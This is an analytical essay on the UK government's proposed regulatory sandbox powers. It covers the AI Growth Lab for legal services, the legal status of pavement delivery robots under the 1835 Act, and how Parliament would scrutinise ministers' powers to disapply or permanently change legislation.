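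Taking part in the scheme does not count as approval or endorsement, according to the UK Government's *Advisory AI Growth Lab to support responsible AI adoption in legal services*. It also brings no funding, safe harbour (protection from enforcement) or letter of comfort (a regulator's written reassurance), according to the official scheme page. A firm that follows the advice and still breaks a rule remains liable. The Legal Services Board described the scheme as a chance to test products in real-world conditions under supervision, but the support listed on the scheme page is mainly discussion and clarification.

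Advice from regulators may be enough for many firms. Penketh reported that BCS's experts saw few outright legal barriers to AI but much uncertainty about how the law applies. They thought the main value of a sandbox was access to regulators. RSS thought that shortages of skills and usable data held back adoption more than regulation did. Both views suggest that the government should try advice before it disapplies a rule, although advice alone would not solve the problem for a robot maker whose product may be illegal on the pavement.

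The legal services scheme could show how often advice is enough, but it has not published any results yet. Applications closed on 27 September, and the organisers planned to choose around a dozen projects, according to Legal Futures' *Legal Services AI Growth Lab opens doors for applications*. Work was due to start on 2 November and the scheme to close on 30 July 2027. Ministers want the statutory powers ready in 2027, so they may have to design the first statutory sandboxes before they know which problems the advisory one could not solve.

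## Who could change the law, and how Parliament would check it

The legal services scheme needed no new law, but a statutory sandbox would need up to three pieces of legislation. The Bill would give ministers a power to modify or disapply legislation temporarily. Ministers would then make a statutory instrument for each sandbox, specifying which requirements it changed and for how long. If the pilots succeeded, ministers could use a further power to make the changes permanent through another statutory instrument.

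DSIT outlined this structure in October 2025, and in May 2026 the UK government promised that the Bill would allow successful changes to "quickly be embedded permanently into law".

Because Parliament can almost never amend an instrument, members who want limits on future sandboxes will have to write them into the Bill itself.

### Delivery robots and the 1835 Act

No court has decided whether a delivery robot is a carriage, and so whether the 1835 ban applies to it. In a letter to a fellow peer, the transport minister Hendy (2025) wrote that robots were likely to count as mechanically propelled vehicles and, if intended or adapted for road use, as motor vehicles. In law a public road includes its pavement, so a robot on the pavement might also have to meet rules written for cars.

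The pedestrian charity Living Streets (2026) told the government that the robots' status was also unresolved under the Road Traffic Act 1988. A sandbox that disapplied only the 1835 ban might therefore leave them illegal. Ministers would probably have to modify both Acts, which would take a Henry VIII power. The radiology rules are secondary legislation, so if Parliament confined the sandbox power to secondary legislation, a radiology pilot could still go ahead but a robot pilot probably couldn't.

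Delivery robots already run in at least seven English towns and cities, according to Living Streets' count in Business Matters' *Living Streets calls for ban on delivery robots as trials spread* (2026). The roads minister, Simon Lightwood, told Parliament in May that the government had not approved any of these services, according to Parallel Parliament's *Delivery Services* (2026). In July he said they operated in partnership with local authorities. A council's agreement cannot override an Act of Parliament, so these services depend on an untested reading of the law.

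A sandbox would make that reading harder to defend. If ministers exempted selected robots from the 1835 ban, they would imply that the ban applied to all the others. They would have to bring the existing fleets into the sandbox or decide whether the police should stop them.

### Ministers or regulators

The web and PDF versions of the UK government's July 2026 guidance both state that government would modify or disapply legislation. The PDF opens with this statement, although it also mentions regulators easing rules. Both versions list "Government legislates for sandbox" as a step before any firm applies.

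Ministers would most likely change the legislation, and regulators would ease their own rules or apply ministers' changes to particular firms. The digital securities sandbox works similarly. The Treasury made regulations for it, and the Bank of England and the FCA decide how the modified rules apply to each participant.

If a regulator could disapply an Act on its own authority, the decision might never come before Parliament, because neither House would have an instrument to vote on. For robots, ministers could lift the 1835 ban by an instrument, and a regulator could then set each operator's speed limit. Lightwood said in July that local leaders would decide whether to hold a trial in their area.

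### What Parliament can do with an instrument

Parliament would normally consider an instrument under one of two procedures. Under the negative procedure, the minister makes the instrument and it stands unless either House votes to annul it, normally within 40 days. The government controls most of the Commons timetable, so MPs who object may never get a debate. Under the affirmative procedure, both Houses must normally approve the instrument before it takes effect, and a Commons committee usually debates it for up to 90 minutes.

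Neither procedure gives Parliament much control over detail. If MPs supported a robot trial but wanted a lower top speed, or no robots on pavements too narrow for a wheelchair to pass, they could not add either condition. They would have to persuade the minister to withdraw the instrument and bring back a better one, or reject the whole sandbox. The Commons has not rejected an instrument since 1979.

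DSIT promised "appropriate" parliamentary scrutiny for both the temporary and the permanent changes, but didn't name a procedure for either. In its July guidance, the UK government added only that it would "lay legislation" to make changes permanent. That doesn't show which procedure it would use, because ministers lay instruments before Parliament under both the affirmative and negative procedures. The government normally publishes a delegated powers memorandum with a bill, explaining why it wants each power and why it chose each procedure. The memorandum and the Bill's clauses will supersede these earlier statements.

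Ministers have made a firmer promise about robots. In a written answer of 15 July, published as UK Parliament's *Delivery Services* (2026), Lightwood said that no permanent regulations will come into force "without detailed public consultation". He did not promise a consultation before the trial, when pedestrians would first be put at risk. The promise covers only robots, and since September ministers have been instructed that public consultations are not always necessary.

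### The case for a broad power

Parliament has too little time to pass a new Act for every old law that needs updating. On the day of the King's Speech, Lightwood told the Commons Transport Committee that pressure on parliamentary time had kept a law on e-scooters and similar vehicles out of the session, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from the Minister for Roads, Department for Transport relating to micromobility* (2026). The government had intended that law to cover small delivery robots too, but it now plans to use the sandbox power for the robots, leaving e-scooters to a later bill.

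In *The Regulating For Growth Bill*, Carr (2026) wrote that the power to make changes permanent "sounds like the mother of all Henry VIII powers", and that he rather hoped it was. He had spent three years developing proposals for a wider bill on regulators.

Carr warned against drafting the power too narrowly. The Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee, which examines the powers that bills give to ministers, had repeatedly criticised the bill that became the Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025. Carr believes the resulting Act is less flexible, so ministers will need another Act sooner. This is a prediction about a law passed only last year. The time needed to legislate again also has to be weighed against the scrutiny that a narrow power secures now.

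E-scooters are better evidence for his view. In 2020 ministers used secondary legislation to allow trials of rental scooters on roads in parts of England. They planned for the trials to last a year but have repeatedly extended them, and private scooters remain illegal on public roads. Ministers could start the trials without a new Act, but they needed one to complete the reform. A power to make changes permanent would have removed that need.

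BILETA, an association of technology law academics, also supported using sandbox evidence as a basis for secondary legislation. Kingman and Vadera want their proposed UK Innovation Office to turn successful trials into reforms. They argue that rules accumulate because departments do not bear the costs. By their figures, the number of words in force in Acts of Parliament rose by about 80 per cent between 2000 and 2020, to 52.5 million. Many of those words will have nothing to do with business, but the volume of law may help explain why Parliament struggles to keep old Acts up to date.

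Kingman and Vadera wanted Parliament to examine new regulation more closely and the government to review major measures within five years. Parliament could apply the same review to any sandbox change that ministers made permanent.

### Temporary changes and permanent ones

In March 2026, Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, asked ministers what legislation the Lab would need (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 26th March 2026*, 2026). He has also warned of an "executive power grab". In 2021, the Lords' Delegated Powers Committee, in *Democracy Denied?*, and the Lords' Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee, in *Government by Diktat*, had already argued more generally that governments were leaving too much policy out of bills and putting it into secondary legislation, which Parliament cannot scrutinise properly.

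Officials write an instrument before Parliament sees it, so firms with access to those officials have an advantage over everyone else. For example, *How Silicon Valley lobbied to put delivery robots on UK pavements* (Warnes, 2026) uses emails released under freedom of information law to describe a long campaign by Starship Technologies, the leading robot operator, which won a series of meetings with senior officials. Lobbying is legal, and Starship may be right about the law. But Living Streets cited a YouGov poll in which 60 per cent of people said the robots should not be on pavements. An MP who agreed with them could propose amendments to a bill but not to an instrument.

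This objection is weaker for a temporary change. A two-year exemption for a few fleets would affect a limited number of streets, and the old law would return if ministers did nothing. If Parliament has passed the Act, it has also debated the principle of a sandbox. Even so, an exemption from an Act should need a vote in both Houses. The Delegated Powers Committee generally expects the affirmative procedure for Henry VIII powers, and suspending a law that protects pedestrians justifies an hour or two of debate.

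A permanent change would apply to everyone, including people in places where nobody had tested it. Milton Keynes has wide paths away from its main roads, and a robot that does well there may block a narrow pavement in Cambridge. Ministers could also be tempted to go further than the evidence supports, for example by legalising heavier robots than the ones in the trial. At a minimum, the Act should allow them to make permanent only changes that a pilot has tested.

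### Two earlier Acts

Parliament has granted powers for both kinds of change before. The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 provides the powers for the digital securities sandbox. The Legislative and Regulatory Reform Act 2006 lets ministers amend Acts to reduce burdens, such as costs and obstacles to efficiency.

| | 2023 Act | 2006 Act |
|---|---|---|
| What ministers can change | Listed financial legislation, to test new technology or practices in market infrastructure | Almost any legislation, to remove or reduce burdens |
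| How long changes last | For the life of the sandbox, with a separate power to make them permanent | Normally permanent |
| Main conditions | The Treasury reports to Parliament on the sandbox before making changes permanent | Six preconditions, including that the order removes no necessary protection |
| Parliament's role | Negative procedure for the digital securities sandbox, affirmative for permanent changes | Negative, affirmative or super-affirmative procedure, and either House can insist on a stricter one than the minister recommends |

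The 2006 Act began as a much broader bill. Critics called it the "Abolition of Parliament Bill", and the government accepted tighter limits before it passed. To make an order under the Act, a minister must believe that only legislation could achieve the aim, that the change is proportionate, and that it strikes a fair balance between the public interest and anyone it harms. The order must not remove a necessary protection or a right that people could reasonably expect to keep, and it must not be constitutionally significant. Ministers also cannot use the Act to amend the Human Rights Act.

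Under the super-affirmative procedure, the minister lays a draft before Parliament for 60 days and must consider any recommendations from either House or its committees. The minister can then revise the draft before the final vote. Parliament cannot amend the text itself, but this procedure comes closest to allowing it.

The sandbox provisions of the 2023 Act are the obvious model for the Bill because they include both a trial and a way to make changes permanent. But they cover one specialised part of finance, where the participants are mostly large institutions. The Bill would cover the whole economy, which makes it much closer in scope to the 2006 Act, so the negative procedure would suit it poorly.

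Parliamentary procedure also did little to slow the digital securities sandbox. The Treasury made the regulations in December 2023, less than six months after the Act passed, but no firm received approval for live business until July 2026. An affirmative vote would probably have added a few weeks to a three-year process.

The Bill could authorise temporary changes under the affirmative procedure, and ministers could then use the 2006 Act, or a copy of its conditions, to make changes permanent. Before a pilot, a minister may have little evidence about whether lifting the 1835 ban would remove a necessary protection from blind pedestrians, but would have much more after a good pilot. Governments have used the 2006 Act sparingly, and it may be too slow for fast-moving technology. Still, ministers should have to explain why it would not be enough, and they did not do so in their notes on the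 Bill or their July guidance.

### Devolved law

The UK government said in May that the Bill would extend and apply to the whole of the UK. The 1835 ban on driving on pavements covers only England and Wales, and Scotland has its own in the Roads (Scotland) Act 1984. Roads are largely devolved in Scotland, while most of the law on vehicles is reserved to Westminster. A single robot sandbox for Great Britain would therefore involve both devolved and reserved law.

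By convention, Westminster does not normally legislate on devolved matters without the consent of the devolved legislature. The convention applies to bills, so the Scottish Parliament might consent to the general power and have no formal say when UK ministers later used it to change the rules for Scottish pavements. The Bill could require separate consent for each instrument that affected devolved law. The 2006 Act is stricter and, with narrow exceptions, does not let UK ministers change devolved Scottish law.

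### Evidence that ministers need the power

Besides the FCA's 40 per cent figure, DSIT claimed that participating companies could expect 6.6 times more investment than they would get without a sandbox.

Simply comparing sandbox firms with other start-ups could not support this claim, because investors already favour the kind of firm that the FCA admits. In a study of the FCA's sandbox for the Bank for International Settlements, Giulio Cornelli and colleagues used the fact that firms entered in successive groups to help separate the effect of entry from the quality of the firms. They found that entry increased the capital a firm raised by about 15 per cent and its chance of raising any by about 50 per cent. These gains are worthwhile but far smaller than a factor of 6.6.

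They also come from a sandbox that cannot disapply Acts. DSIT's other example was an innovation hub in Singapore, whose participants "reported" more investment. Firms have been doing live business in the UK's own statutory sandbox for digital securities for only a few months, which is too short a time to show an economic return.

DSIT also said that lifting legal barriers to AI could be worth billions of pounds by 2035, citing preliminary analysis of case studies in legal services and planning. Some of that value may not depend on the new power, because the government has since opened the legal services Lab without changing any law, and DSIT did not identify a rule that stops AI from helping planners.

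In a preliminary estimate, the government says simpler certification and approval for crewless ships would save the industry about £1.3 million a year. It also cites analysis suggesting that the UK could win a tenth of a world market worth $217.6 billion by 2033. Winning that share would depend on much more than British shipping law, including whether other countries let the ships into their ports.

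The better argument for the power to modify legislation is that some laws block specific products, as they clearly do with autonomous radiology. The argument is weaker for delivery robots, which already operate in several cities, although the government says legal uncertainty discourages investment in them.

Even where a law blocks a product, ministers may not need a general power to change it. They already know they want to test robots, so the Bill itself could authorise a trial until a fixed date. MPs could then debate the speed limit and the width of the pavements, and vote on amendments. Technical details such as braking standards would still belong in a statutory instrument. A clause for each planned use would make the Bill longer, but ministers would then need the general power only for products nobody had thought of when the Bill passed.
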